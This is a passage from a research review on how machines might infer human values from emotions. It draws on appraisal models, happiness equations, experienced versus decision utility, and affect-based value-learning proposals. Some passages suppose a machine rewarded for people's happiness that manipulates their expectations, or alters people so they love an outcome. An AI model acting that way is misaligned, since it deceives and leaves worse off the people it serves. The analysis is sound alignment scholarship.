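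More trust makes both appraisals stronger, and caring more about being behind makes them much stronger. If the player had stolen too, they would still have left with nothing, but both appraisals would be zero because someone who steals can never end up behind.

To turn appraisals into feelings, the model rescales them, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

predicted intensity = logistic(0.4 × sum of weight × appraisal + constant)

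The logistic function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Houlihan and colleagues learned the weights from people's predictions, using a method that sets unneeded weights to zero. Envy's largest weight, 4.8, is on the gain if the opponent had split. Its weight on the prediction error is −2.9, so an unpleasant surprise about being behind increases envy. The model therefore predicts more envy for the third player in the table than for the other two. Guilt's largest weight is on how much the player minds being ahead. Gratitude rises with the money won but falls if the player wanted to look like a fierce competitor.

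Each of the 20 emotions has its own pattern of weights. The patterns indicate what a feeling is about, information that Ong and colleagues found missing from lists of numbers. Envy here is mostly about the opponent's lead, so an observer who knows the weights can connect the feeling to a particular wish.

But the weights come from a single game. For example, observers thought almost every outcome would surprise the player, so the data contain little information about what makes one outcome more surprising than another. The researchers call this an identifiability problem.

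### How well the predictions matched

To fit the model, Houlihan and colleagues showed 554 observers a video of a real negotiation, which ended before the contestants revealed their choices. For eight games, each observer then saw a photograph of a player from before the reveal, the size of the jackpot (from $2 to $207,365) and both players' choices, and rated how strongly the player in the photograph would feel each emotion.

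For the test, 1,512 other observers did the same for 20 players, each described by a short phrase such as "Boxing coach" or "Software engineer at Google".

The researchers measured agreement with Lin's concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of predictions + variance of ratings + (difference between their means)²)

An ordinary correlation shows only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Concordance is also lower when predictions are too high, too low or too spread out. If people rate three emotions at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and a model predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the concordance is 0.57.

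The researchers compared the full model with two reduced versions. In one, simulated players choose at random, so their choices carry no information about their motives. The other still infers motives from choices but predicts all 20 emotions from just two appraisals, the achieved utility and prediction error for money.

| Model | All predictions | Differences between individual players |
|---|---|---|
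| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money as the only motive | 0.663 | 0.116 |

Even the money-only model does fairly well overall, presumably because it is easy to predict that winners will feel better than losers. The last column removes this advantage by comparing what observers predicted for a described player with what they predicted for an unspecified one in the same position. For instance, they expected a woman who runs a centre for elderly people to feel more joy than an unspecified player after a mutual split, and less fury after a betrayal. Only the full model captured a substantial part of these differences. Observers also disagreed about many players, which limits how well any model could do.

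The full model, however, started from a separate group of observers' ratings of each described player's motives and beliefs, rather than inferring them from details such as a job title. The observers thought that a software engineer who split minded being behind more than a city councillor who split. From this, the model predicted more envy for the engineer if the opponent stole, and so did the people in the test. The result shows that the model can predict feelings from motives much as people do, but not that it can infer the motives. The observers also based their ratings on a face and an occupation, so the model probably reproduced some stereotypes.

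### Mistaking fairness for greed

The money-only model did particularly badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also did poorly on joy, because observers expected players who split and took half the jackpot to be about as happy as players who stole and took all of it.

These prediction errors would become errors about preferences if a machine used the same model in reverse, to infer what players value from how they feel. Suppose one player is delighted with $5,000 from a split and another is equally delighted with $10,000 from a theft. If the model treats money as the only source of joy, and both players expected the same amount, the machine would infer that the player who split cares more about money than the player who stole.

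The machine would also misread guilt. A player who steals the whole $10,000 has won as much as the rules allow, but may still look miserable. The machine could infer that the player had hoped for even more or doesn't care about money, but it couldn't infer that the player would feel better after giving half of it back.

If a player felt envy, the machine would detect that they were unhappy and infer that they wanted more money. If it paid each contestant an extra $5,000, the player who had split would be better off but would still have $10,000 less than the other player.

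The full model avoids these errors, but it has no term for breaking a promise, even though contestants usually promise to split. If a thief feels guilty about lying, the model can explain the guilt only by a dislike of being ahead or a concern for reputation. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that any version of their first stage is a hypothesis about which preferences are involved.

### What observers expect and what faces show

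The researchers wanted to model people's intuitive theory of emotion, and they did not test whether that theory is accurate. They could not have done so with these data, because they created the 640 games in the test by combining players, jackpots and choices. Nobody had played those games, so there were no real feelings to compare with the predictions.

Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) used real reactions in a companion study, *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*. They cut 88 silent five-second clips from the gameshow, each showing one player at the moment of the reveal, and asked 93 people which of the four outcomes each player was reacting to. People were right 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody scored above 53 per cent.

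When both players had split, people identified the outcome correctly 54 per cent of the time. When both had tried to steal and left with nothing, people were right only 16 per cent of the time, well below chance, and their most common answer was that both had split. They did even worse on these clips when they were fully confident.

The researchers explained this by combining two kinds of judgment from other groups of people. One group read descriptions of the games, without seeing the reactions, and predicted what the players would feel. Another watched the clips, without knowing the outcome, and rated what the players seemed to feel. The model then compares the two:

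P(outcome | emotion) ∝ P(outcome) × P(people expect this emotion after the outcome)

The model averages the result over the emotions that people saw in a clip. Its agreement with the 93 observers' guesses was 0.869 on the concordance measure. Another version, which assumed that observers know how players' faces really look after each outcome, scored 0.655.

Suppose, for illustration, that observers expect 80 per cent of players to smile after a mutual split and 10 per cent after a mutual theft. If they consider only these two outcomes and think them equally likely, a smile makes them 89 per cent sure of a split. But if half of players actually smile after a mutual theft, perhaps from embarrassment, the correct figure is 62 per cent. The observers reason correctly from a wrong likelihood model. A machine that copied that model would regularly mistake people who had tried to take everything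 for people who were willing to share.

The contestants knew they were on television and may have hidden or exaggerated their reactions, so the error rates may differ in private. The study also withheld the outcome, which an observer in daily life often knows. Houlihan (2022), in *A computational framework for emotion understanding*, argues that an expression that is ambiguous by itself can become informative once the observer has some idea of what the person is likely to feel. The observer's expectation then matters more, so a wrong one does more harm.

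### Beyond the gameshow

A game of this kind is easy to describe in full with two choices and a sum of money. Houlihan and colleagues point out that most social situations are harder to describe, and that modeling them would require another way to identify what matters. Language models now offer one way to do this. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a language model to propose what a person might be thinking and to estimate how likely the person's actions would be given each thought. A separate program did the Bayesian calculation. This removes much of the work of building a model by hand, but the language model's errors about people directly affect the likelihoods.

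The inference from choices to motives has already moved to everyday stories. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, told participants about, for example, two people at a food truck who take bites from the same burrito. A language model lists what the pair could have done instead, such as fetching a knife, and scores each option for effort, physical or emotional exposure, and how well it meets their goal. A Bayesian model then infers how much they wanted the food. It includes a cost that depends on their relationship:

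discomfort = exposure × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows. Sharing bites is awkward for colleagues, so colleagues who share a burrito must have wanted it badly, whereas a couple might share one without much appetite. Participants reasoned this way too. Without the discomfort term, the model's conclusion was nearly the same whatever the relationship, much as the money-only model cannot account for fairness.

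Across six experiments with 1,554 people, the full model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgments at about 0.99. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.854 from the gameshow, because they are ordinary correlations and are based on averages over many stories. More impressively, settings fitted only to stories about food worked almost as well for stories about things like sharing earbuds or discussing salaries. But the model infers desires and relationships from actions and doesn't include emotions.

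Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) did include emotions in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. They generated 1,280 questions about everyday situations and put them to 567 people and three language models. In one story, Amy gets into one college, is rejected by another and feels joyful, and the question is which college she wanted. On such questions about goals, individual participants agreed with the majority 86 per cent of the time. When they had to choose among four emotions in the same set of stories, they agreed 64 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

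In another set of stories, about safety and expectations, participants agreed with one another on the emotion 69 per cent of the time, but the labels the researchers derived from appraisal theory matched the majority's choice only 41 per cent of the time. A designer who took labels directly from the theory would therefore often misjudge even what people think others feel. Houlihan and colleagues avoided this problem by learning the link between appraisals and emotions from people's judgments.

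Results for language models vary with the task. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports that, in a test that included a version of Split or Steal, the models were poor at connecting outcomes and appraisals with specific emotions. *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction* (2026) reports that working out what the person had expected helps language models most, while telling them only that an expectation was violated tends to mislead them. The gameshow model also did worse when it could no longer infer expectations from a player's choice.

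All these comparisons treat an observer's opinion as the right answer. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) instead collected 1,000 accounts of real events from people who had lived through them, along with those people's own appraisals and emotions. Five outsiders read each account in a subset of 500 and judged what the person had thought and felt. The outsiders' ratings were distributed much like the people's own overall, but the outsiders tended to overestimate how urgent the events had seemed. They also named fewer emotions and rated the unpleasant ones as slightly less intense, though they mentioned guilt, loneliness, panic and confusion relatively often.

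An outsider who mistakenly sees guilt may also infer a wish to make amends that the person never had. The people described the events from memory and with a chatbot's help, so their own reports are fallible too, but those reports are closer to the feelings than a stranger's guess. The strongest of the six language models in the study matched or outperformed the outsiders on some tasks but were weaker at explaining how the person had judged the event. A model that predicted emotions well also did not always respond correctly when the researchers changed the appraisal it was given.

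## Moment-to-moment happiness as a measure of what people want

Outsiders often misjudge what someone else felt, so a machine might do better to ask people directly. Even if they answer honestly and accurately, the machine still needs a way to interpret the answers. The simplest is to treat reported pleasantness as reward, so that a happier answer indicates a more valued outcome. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how happiness rises and falls as people win and lose small sums. Their results show why this interpretation would lead the machine to wrong conclusions about what people value.

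### Rating happiness while gambling

In the main experiment, 26 people lay in a brain scanner and made 150 choices between a safe sum and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness by moving a marker along a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy". Although no prize was larger than £3, ratings typically changed by 17 points out of 100 from one to the next. Participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise with it. Their average rating went from 60 to 54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

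Rutledge and colleagues explained the ratings with this equation:

happiness now = w₀ + w₁ × Σ γᵏ × certain reward + w₂ × Σ γᵏ × expected value + w₃ × Σ γᵏ × prediction error

Each Σ adds up all the trials so far, and k is the number of trials since the one in question. The terms are:

- **w₀**, the person's baseline. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, which applies the same equation to depression, treats it as a happiness set point.
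- **Certain reward**, the safe sum, if the person chose it. The other two terms are then zero for that trial.
- **Expected value**, the average payout of the gamble, if the person chose to gamble. An even chance of £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1.
- **Prediction error**, the actual payout minus the expected value. Winning the £2 gives +£1, and losing gives −£1.
- **γ**, a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.61, so £1 received five trials ago had only 0.61⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the effect of £1 received just now.

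All three weights were positive on average, and w₃ was larger than w₂. This matters because the expected value appears twice, once by itself and once inside the prediction error. Leaving earlier trials aside, a gamble contributes

w₂ × expected value + w₃ × (payout − expected value) = w₃ × payout − (w₃ − w₂) × expected value

A higher expectation therefore lowers happiness once the result is known. Winning nothing makes people less happy if they could have won £2, but happier if they could have lost £2.

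Expectations can also make people happier. In a version with 21 people, the researchers hid half of the gambles' results. Choosing a gamble with good odds made participants happier even when they never learned how it turned out.

When the researchers fitted the equation to each participant separately, it explained an average of 47 per cent of the variation in that person's ratings. They then put a shorter version of the task into a free smartphone game, where 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. They divided the players into 92 groups of about 200. The three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on prediction error was larger than the weight on expected value in all but one. When the researchers used weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in the other experiments, the median share of variation explained was lower, though still above 23 per cent.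 A machine that meets a new user has no ratings from that person to fit, so it too must rely on weights estimated from other people.

Later work supports the equation. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) repeated the study after registering their plans in advance. The results mostly held up, according to the entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in FORRT's public atlas of replications. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* reports that a version with an added term for gradual drift explained 47 to 69 per cent of the variation in four datasets. Prediction error again had more weight than expected value.

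The latest reward alone accounted for much less of the variation in happiness, 16 and 20 per cent in the two studies of *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026).

### Two people who receive the same six dollars

The bias is clearest in a simplified case where only prediction error affects feelings and has a weight of 1, so a feeling equals the amount received minus the amount expected. Maya and Tom, who value money equally, each receive $6.

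| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | $2 | $10 |
| Received | $6 | $6 |
| Feeling | +4 | −4 |
| Value of the $6, if feeling is read as reward | 4 | −4 |
| Value of the $6, if the expectation is added back | 6 | 6 |

A machine that treats feeling as reward concludes that Maya likes getting $6 and Tom would rather not have it, so it would give another $6 to Maya. If the machine adds each person's expectation to their feeling, it correctly infers that both value the money at 6.

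This correction requires a separate measure of what each person expected. A feeling of +4 could come from someone who values the outcome at 6 and expected 2, or from someone who values it at 12 and expected 8. In the gambling task, the odds on the screen provided that measure. At home, a machine would have to ask people beforehand what they expected, or look at their faces both before and after the result. Seeing both expressions helped observers work out what Grace believed about the plane.

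The full equation reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the weights were 1 on expected value and 2 on prediction error, for example, Maya's feeling would be 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 and Tom's would be 1 × 10 + 2 × (−4) = 2. Tom would no longer seem to dislike the money, but Maya would still seem to value it five times as much as he does.

Averaging happiness over many days creates another problem. Somebody who gets $10 every day soon expects $10, and somebody who gets $2 every day expects $2. In the simplified case, both have a happiness of 0, so the machine would infer that the two incomes are equally good. Rutledge and colleagues connect their findings to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to adapt to lasting changes in their circumstances.

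Feelings also carry over from one event to the next. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, a pleasant surprise of £2 on the previous trial still counts for £1.22, enough to outweigh an unpleasant surprise of £1 now. A system like EMPATHIC, which attributes each reaction to the latest event, would record the unpleasant surprise as something the person liked.

### Profiting from low expectations

A machine that only observes can make these errors, but one rewarded for making people feel good could also manipulate their expectations. Suppose that Tom expects $10 and the machine has $10 to give him. If it gives him the full $10, his happiness is 0. If it first persuades him to expect nothing and then gives him $6, his happiness is +6, although he has $4 less than he would have had. The machine would also choose manipulation under the invented weights, which give the honest payment a score of 10 and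 the manipulation a score of 12.

Rutledge and colleagues describe a version of this trick for airlines. Passengers might welcome a one-hour delay if they had first heard that there was a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay. The expected delay is then three hours, and the real one is two hours shorter. In the equation, the overall effect is 2w₃ − 3w₂, which is positive whenever w₃ is more than one and a half times w₂. The researchers think this would be true for the average passenger, but they warn that mentioning such a long delay could hurt the airline in other ways. They also point out that low expectations make people less happy while they wait, which limits the gain from lowering them.

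Rewarding the machine for the sum of Tom's feeling and his expectation removes its incentive to manipulate him. The honest payment then scores 0 + 10 = 10, and the manipulation scores 6 + 0 = 6. This works only if the machine can't tamper with the record of what Tom expected, for example by getting him to report high hopes he doesn't have.

A newer experiment raises doubts about whether the repair works at all. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a learning task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness depended on how surprising it was to win (the probability prediction error), not on how much people won. If someone wins on a one-in-five chance, the surprise is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 whether the prize is £1 or £10, so adding back the expectation would recover nothing about how much they value the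 larger prize. Participants' choices did depend on reward size, so in this task behaviour contained information about preferences that happiness did not.

That result may hold only in tasks where people are learning and the size of the prize gives them no useful information. People in the 2014 task had nothing to learn because they already knew the odds. But a machine that infers what people want from their feelings would have to determine which kind of situation they are in, and everyday life mixes both.

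Feelings can still reveal a good deal about preferences if the model includes the right causes. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, added a partner who also received rewards. Unequal rewards made people less happy on average, whether they received more or less than their partner. How much each kind of inequality affected a participant's happiness predicted how generous they were in a separate money-sharing game. This is close to the aim of reverse appraisal, since a pattern of feelings in one setting revealed a preference that also appeared in people's choices in another, although a single happiness rating would not have been enough to reveal it.

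### From prediction error to anger or despair

The happiness equation has only one output, so it can't distinguish an angry person from a frightened one. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, start from much the same quantity and derive several appraisals from it. They simulate a person as a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Whenever something happens, the program computes

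prediction error = learning rate × (reward now + discounted value of the best next action − value expected before)

This error counts changes in prospects as well as payments. If the internet fails during an online exam, the student's prospects drop at once, long before any mark is lost. The model uses it, together with other things the program has learned, to compute four appraisals:

| Appraisal | How the model computes it |
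|---|---|
| Suddenness | How rarely this action has led to this situation before |
| Goal relevance | Size of the prediction error, whether good or bad |
| Conduciveness | Prediction error limited to between −1 and 1, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Power | Average value of the available actions minus the value of the worst one |

A classifier then matches the four numbers to emotions, using a table from Scherer's version of appraisal theory. For example, a computer crash during important work might be equally bad for the goals of a trainee and an expert. The trainee doesn't know what to do, so no action is better than another and power is zero, which leads to despair. The expert can fix the fault but will lose time, which leads to anger. A machine that recorded only displeasure could not infer that the trainee needs somebody to repair the computer and the expert mostly needs a later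 deadline.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 11 short stories, each meant to evoke one emotion, and asked readers how the main character would feel. In the first experiment, 42 people rated seven emotions for each of seven stories, and the model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in their average ratings. When 30 other people had to match each story with a single emotion, the figure was 92 per cent. For four similar unpleasant emotions (anxiety, despair, irritation and rage), the model accounted for 29 per cent of the variation when readers rated each emotion freely and 62 per cent when they matched each story with one emotion.

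The high figures partly reflect the study's design. The researchers wrote the stories to fit the theory's description of each emotion, built a simulated task for each story by hand, and trained the classifier on the same theory. The readers were also judging fictional characters, so the test didn't measure anyone's actual feelings.

Four appraisals are also too few. The model gives sadness and anxiety exactly the same four numbers, and fear and despair almost the same. No experiment required the model to distinguish the two emotions in either pair, because they appeared in different experiments. Yet a sad person may want something back, while an anxious person wants to prevent something. Conduciveness has the same weakness as the happiness rating, because an outcome that only meets expectations scores a neutral 0.5 no matter how valuable it is.

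Zhang and colleagues use their model only to predict feelings from goals. A machine that used it for reverse appraisal would at least treat people's expectations as something to infer, whereas a machine that treats feelings as reward ignores those expectations.

People also form expectations about their own feelings. Heffner, Frömer and colleagues recorded brain activity during social learning to see whether violations of these expectations have their own neural signature, in *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*. The work follows four experiments from 2021 with 1,016 people, most of whom received unfair offers in an ultimatum game. Before each offer, participants stated how much money they expected and marked how they expected to feel on a grid of valence and arousal. Afterwards they marked how they did feel, and the difference between the two marks is the emotion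 prediction error.

Feeling worse than expected predicted that people would reject an offer more strongly than receiving less money than expected did. In a variation where the participant's own payment did not depend on the choice, the two predicted choices about equally strongly. When the analysis left out expectations, the size of the offer predicted choices better than the feeling did. So a machine that records only how people feel after an event would miss how that feeling compares with what they expected to feel, which best predicts what they do next.

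The EEG study found separate signals for the two kinds of error, but Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, in *Emotion and prediction errors*, ask which components of emotion account for the difference. Valence and arousal alone don't show that an offer felt bad because it was unfair, and that reason reveals the preference.

### Experienced utility and decision utility

Calling Tom's −4 an error assumes that the machine should find out how much he wants the money. If it should find out how good his experience was, −4 is correct, because he was disappointed. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls the first target decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. It calls the second experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. This is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility".

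They illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. His choices suggest that he values the toasters equally, even though his face shows that he enjoys using one less than the other.

Normal memory can also separate moment-to-moment happiness from what people want. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

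For most participants, the pain eased noticeably during the extra half-minute. Their average rating on a 14-point scale fell from 8.5 after 60 seconds to 4.4 after 90, and 17 of these 21 people chose the longer trial. If the pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell steadily, the second-by-second total would be 510 for the short trial and about 704 for the long one. People seem to have remembered something like the average of the worst moment and the last, rather than this total. That average is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one, so the long trial would leave the better memory despite involving 38 per cent more pain.

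Kahneman and colleagues call the feeling at a given moment "instant utility" and argue that the value of an episode should be the sum of instant utility over time. Rutledge's ratings measure instant utility. A machine could add them up and avoid the distortions of memory, but the total would include every effect of expectations. By this standard, the machine that talked Tom into expecting nothing may have done better than the one that gave him $10, even though Tom would presumably rather have the $10.

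Kahneman and colleagues claim only that their method applies where somebody has already judged that pleasure and pain are the right criterion. They do not claim that this criterion fits everything people care about.

### When people would not choose what makes them happier

For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. Respondents read about pairs of options and said which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time.

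The disagreements followed a pattern. One question offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with about 6 hours.

| Group | Happier with more sleep, but would choose the money | Happier with the money, but would choose more sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 12% | 1% |
| National sample | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 23% | 1% |

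If the answers had differed only through carelessness, the last two columns should have been more alike. In all seven questions where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than said it would make them happier. A machine that inferred preferences from happiness would therefore tend to underestimate how much people want money, whereas the money-only model of the gameshow overestimated it.

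Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin proposed that the size of a payoff matters more when people choose, while its contrast with a reference point matters more when they judge happiness. This explanation, which Benjamin and colleagues cite, fits well with the happiness equation because an expectation is one such reference point.

People also care about things other than their own happiness. The students rated each option on 11 other aspects of life. Apart from happiness, the aspects that best explained their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor, accounting for 38 per cent of the variation in choices by itself. The other 11 aspects together accounted for 21 per cent, and all 12 for only 41 per cent.

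Expected happiness was a worse guide to important decisions than to small ones. Only 5 per cent of students said they would choose an apple or an orange when they expected the other fruit to make them happier. When the choice was between following an interest and pursuing a practical career, 35 per cent would choose the career even though they expected the interest to make them happier, and 3 per cent would do the reverse. These percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness. A machine that had learned from snack choices that people nearly always choose what they expect to make them happier would be overconfident when giving career advice.

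The wording of the question mattered too. In Denver, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11 per cent of the time and with expected happiness 17 per cent. Asking people to evaluate their lives may prompt them to consider some goals besides feeling happy.

These surveys compare two predictions, so they cannot show whether the better-paid job would actually make anyone less happy. The choices were also hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the conflict, because the average gap between the answers fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points when different people answered each one.

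The same team later studied a real decision, surveying students from 23 medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train (UCLA Anderson Review, *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*). The rankings matched expected happiness and life satisfaction about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Some students had given priority to prestige or to a place their spouse preferred. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that people valued improvements in family well-being, financial security and health most, ahead of happiness and life satisfaction in the abstract.

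### Feelings or choices as the target

The case for experienced utility is that people often choose badly by their own standards. The man with the toasters would surely want someone to remove the faulty one, even though his choices don't show it. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people also underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A machine that learned from choices would treat these mistakes as preferences.

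The case for decision utility is that people may knowingly give up some happiness for something else. A student can choose the better-paid job to support her parents while knowing that she would feel happier with more sleep. A machine that steered her towards more sleep would overrule her, even if it predicted her mood accurately. Kahneman later moved away from happiness as the goal. UCLA Anderson Review quotes him as saying in 2018 that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which leads in "completely different directions". Some proposals for safe AI nevertheless equate human values with affect, which makes it hard to describe the student's choice as anything but a mistake.

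Choosing can itself produce feelings, which complicates both cases. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, point out that the usual method of inferring welfare from choices has problems when choosing causes guilt, pride or anxiety. Somebody who gives money to a collector at the door, for example, may have preferred that nobody knock. The gift looks like a preference for giving, although the person gave partly to escape guilt. The researchers propose combining choices with reports of well-being.

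A machine that combined them would still need a rule for choosing between them when they conflict. One approach is to show people the conflict. When Kahneman and colleagues described the long and short cold-water trials side by side, almost everyone preferred the short one, so the original choice looks like an error of memory. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about choices that went against their expected happiness, only 7 per cent called them a mistake, and 23 per cent thought they would regret them.

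## Proposals to define human values through affect

Any rule for deciding whether to favor people's feelings or their choices requires some idea of what a value is. Two proposals from 2016 take that idea from a theory of emotion. One defines human values by the feelings attached to them, and the other uses the emotional systems of the mammalian brain as a first guess at what people value. Both are outlines, with no working system or experiment to support them.

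### Values as concepts that carry a feeling

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts by rejecting the economist's concept of preference, a function that takes the state of a person and the world and returns a decision. The concept is convenient because economists can use it without knowing why the person made that decision. Sotala, who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), thinks a machine has to account for the reasons behind people's decisions.

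One of his examples is a test called Less Is More, in which a child points at one of two trays and gets the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so receive two, although they understand the rule. Their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. Another example comes from American law, which once held that landowners owned the air above their land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine whose only data was that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have inferred that most of them would lose little by the change, because it would have had no information about why they wanted the ownership.

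*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) later made a broader case that preferences do not adequately represent values. It pointed out that some values are hard to compare on a single scale, and that people partly construct their preferences.

Sotala's alternative relies on the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent gets now, and the value of a situation, which is the reward the agent can expect from then on. No animal can observe how many descendants its actions will produce, so evolution favoured brains that find some things rewarding, such as food and play, and others unpleasant, such as injury. The brain then has to learn which situations lead to these rewards. To do that efficiently, it needs concepts that group situations by what they lead to, even if they look different. Similarly, a program that DeepMind trained on Atari games formed similar representations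 of Space Invaders screens that looked different but had similar values.

Emotions help with this grouping. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession have little in common physically, but someone who appraises both as the loss of something valued will feel sad about both. Sotala suggests that the feeling attached to a concept at least partly stores its learned value. On this view, human values are concepts that stand for situations in which people have received rewards, and people come to value those situations for their own sake. The feelings change with context. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they want and like it when their bodies lack salt.

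The same process can attach a feeling to the wrong things. Sotala describes a person who fears snakes, turns down a trip to the zoo, and gradually becomes anxious about any situation that might lead to an invitation. He gives this as evidence that feelings work like a value function, in which a bad outcome lowers the value of whatever tends to precede it. But a learned value is only an estimate. Suppose a visit with a snake is worth −10 to this person, a visit without one is worth +5, and one visit in ten includes a snake. The average visit is then worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If they expect a snake every time, they will value a visit at −10, and because they never go, they never find out that they are wrong. A machine that took their values directly from their feelings would help them avoid zoos, even though the average visit would be good for them.

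Sotala also admits that the value function may not lie entirely in pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Kent Berridge, who studies pleasure in the brain, found that wanting and liking depend on different processes, so people can want things they do not like. Sotala concentrates on liking because wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion than a value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. The conjecture is doubtful, since people in surveys knowingly chose options that they expected to make them less happy, and few of them considered this a mistake.

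### What the definition implies for design

A machine built on this definition would first learn what a particular person finds rewarding. Sotala's candidates include food, the absence of pain, pleasant emotions, moral intuitions, and perhaps needs for competence, autonomy and closeness to others. The machine would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. When it was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and so how they would come to value it.

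People's values often conflict, and Sotala wants the machine to predict how a person would resolve those conflicts. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who describes people thinking about a dilemma such as abortion from one side and then the other until one side feels right. The order in which someone considers several dilemmas may affect how they resolve them, so there may be no single correct result.

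A machine that estimates how people would come to value a future could alter them to love the result, which is the flaw Hibbard conceded in 2012. Sotala's safeguard is to make the machine judge its actions by the person's existing values, so it may not rewrite the person's brain unless that is acceptable under those values. Hibbard's later design similarly relies on present values. But Sotala would also let the machine nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, as long as their current values allow it. The safeguard therefore depends a good deal on how accurately the machine has mapped people's feelings about nudging, a subject many of them have probably never thought about.

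Sotala assesses his own framework against eight criteria and finds it too vague to make new predictions. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, as when an addict who wants to quit takes the drug, although he criticizes the economist's concept of preference partly for the same failing.

### Seven mammalian systems as a first guess

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) focus more on where a machine should begin than on defining values. They informally divide human values into values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotional circuits deep in the brain for nearly five decades. He identified seven systems and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words.

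| System | What it does, according to Sarma and Hay |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration and the search for food or safety, and enables the other systems |
| RAGE | Directs the animal against a particular threat; usually unpleasant, though winning can feel good |
| FEAR | Produces an unpleasant state, at first often motionless, that can turn into flight or rage |
| LUST | Drives courtship and reproduction, and feels bad when frustrated |
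| CARE | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Causes pain at separation and pushes the animal towards others |
| PLAY | Produces light-hearted behaviour that builds friendships and teaches skills |

This list separates needs that a valence scale would combine. A frightened child and a lonely child both feel bad, but the first needs safety and the second needs company.

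In Sarma and Hay's plan, the seven systems provide the prior, which inverse reinforcement learning then refines. To show the danger of a poor prior, they imagine a household robot that serves the family pet for dinner because it knows the pet is nutritious but not what the pet means to the family.

A better prior would let a robot learn human values from fewer examples. In an invented case, a robot is trying to work out whether a family keeps its cat for company or for food. Each time it sees someone feed the cat, the evidence favours company by 1.5 to 1. If the robot starts out 50 per cent sure that the cat is kept for company, it needs 12 such observations to become 99 per cent sure. If it starts at 90 per cent because it knows that mammals tend to care for those they live with, it needs only 6. Sarma and Hay stress that learning from fewer examples leaves less time for harmful mistakes.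 They add that a good prior might make some safety methods practical that would otherwise require too much computation.

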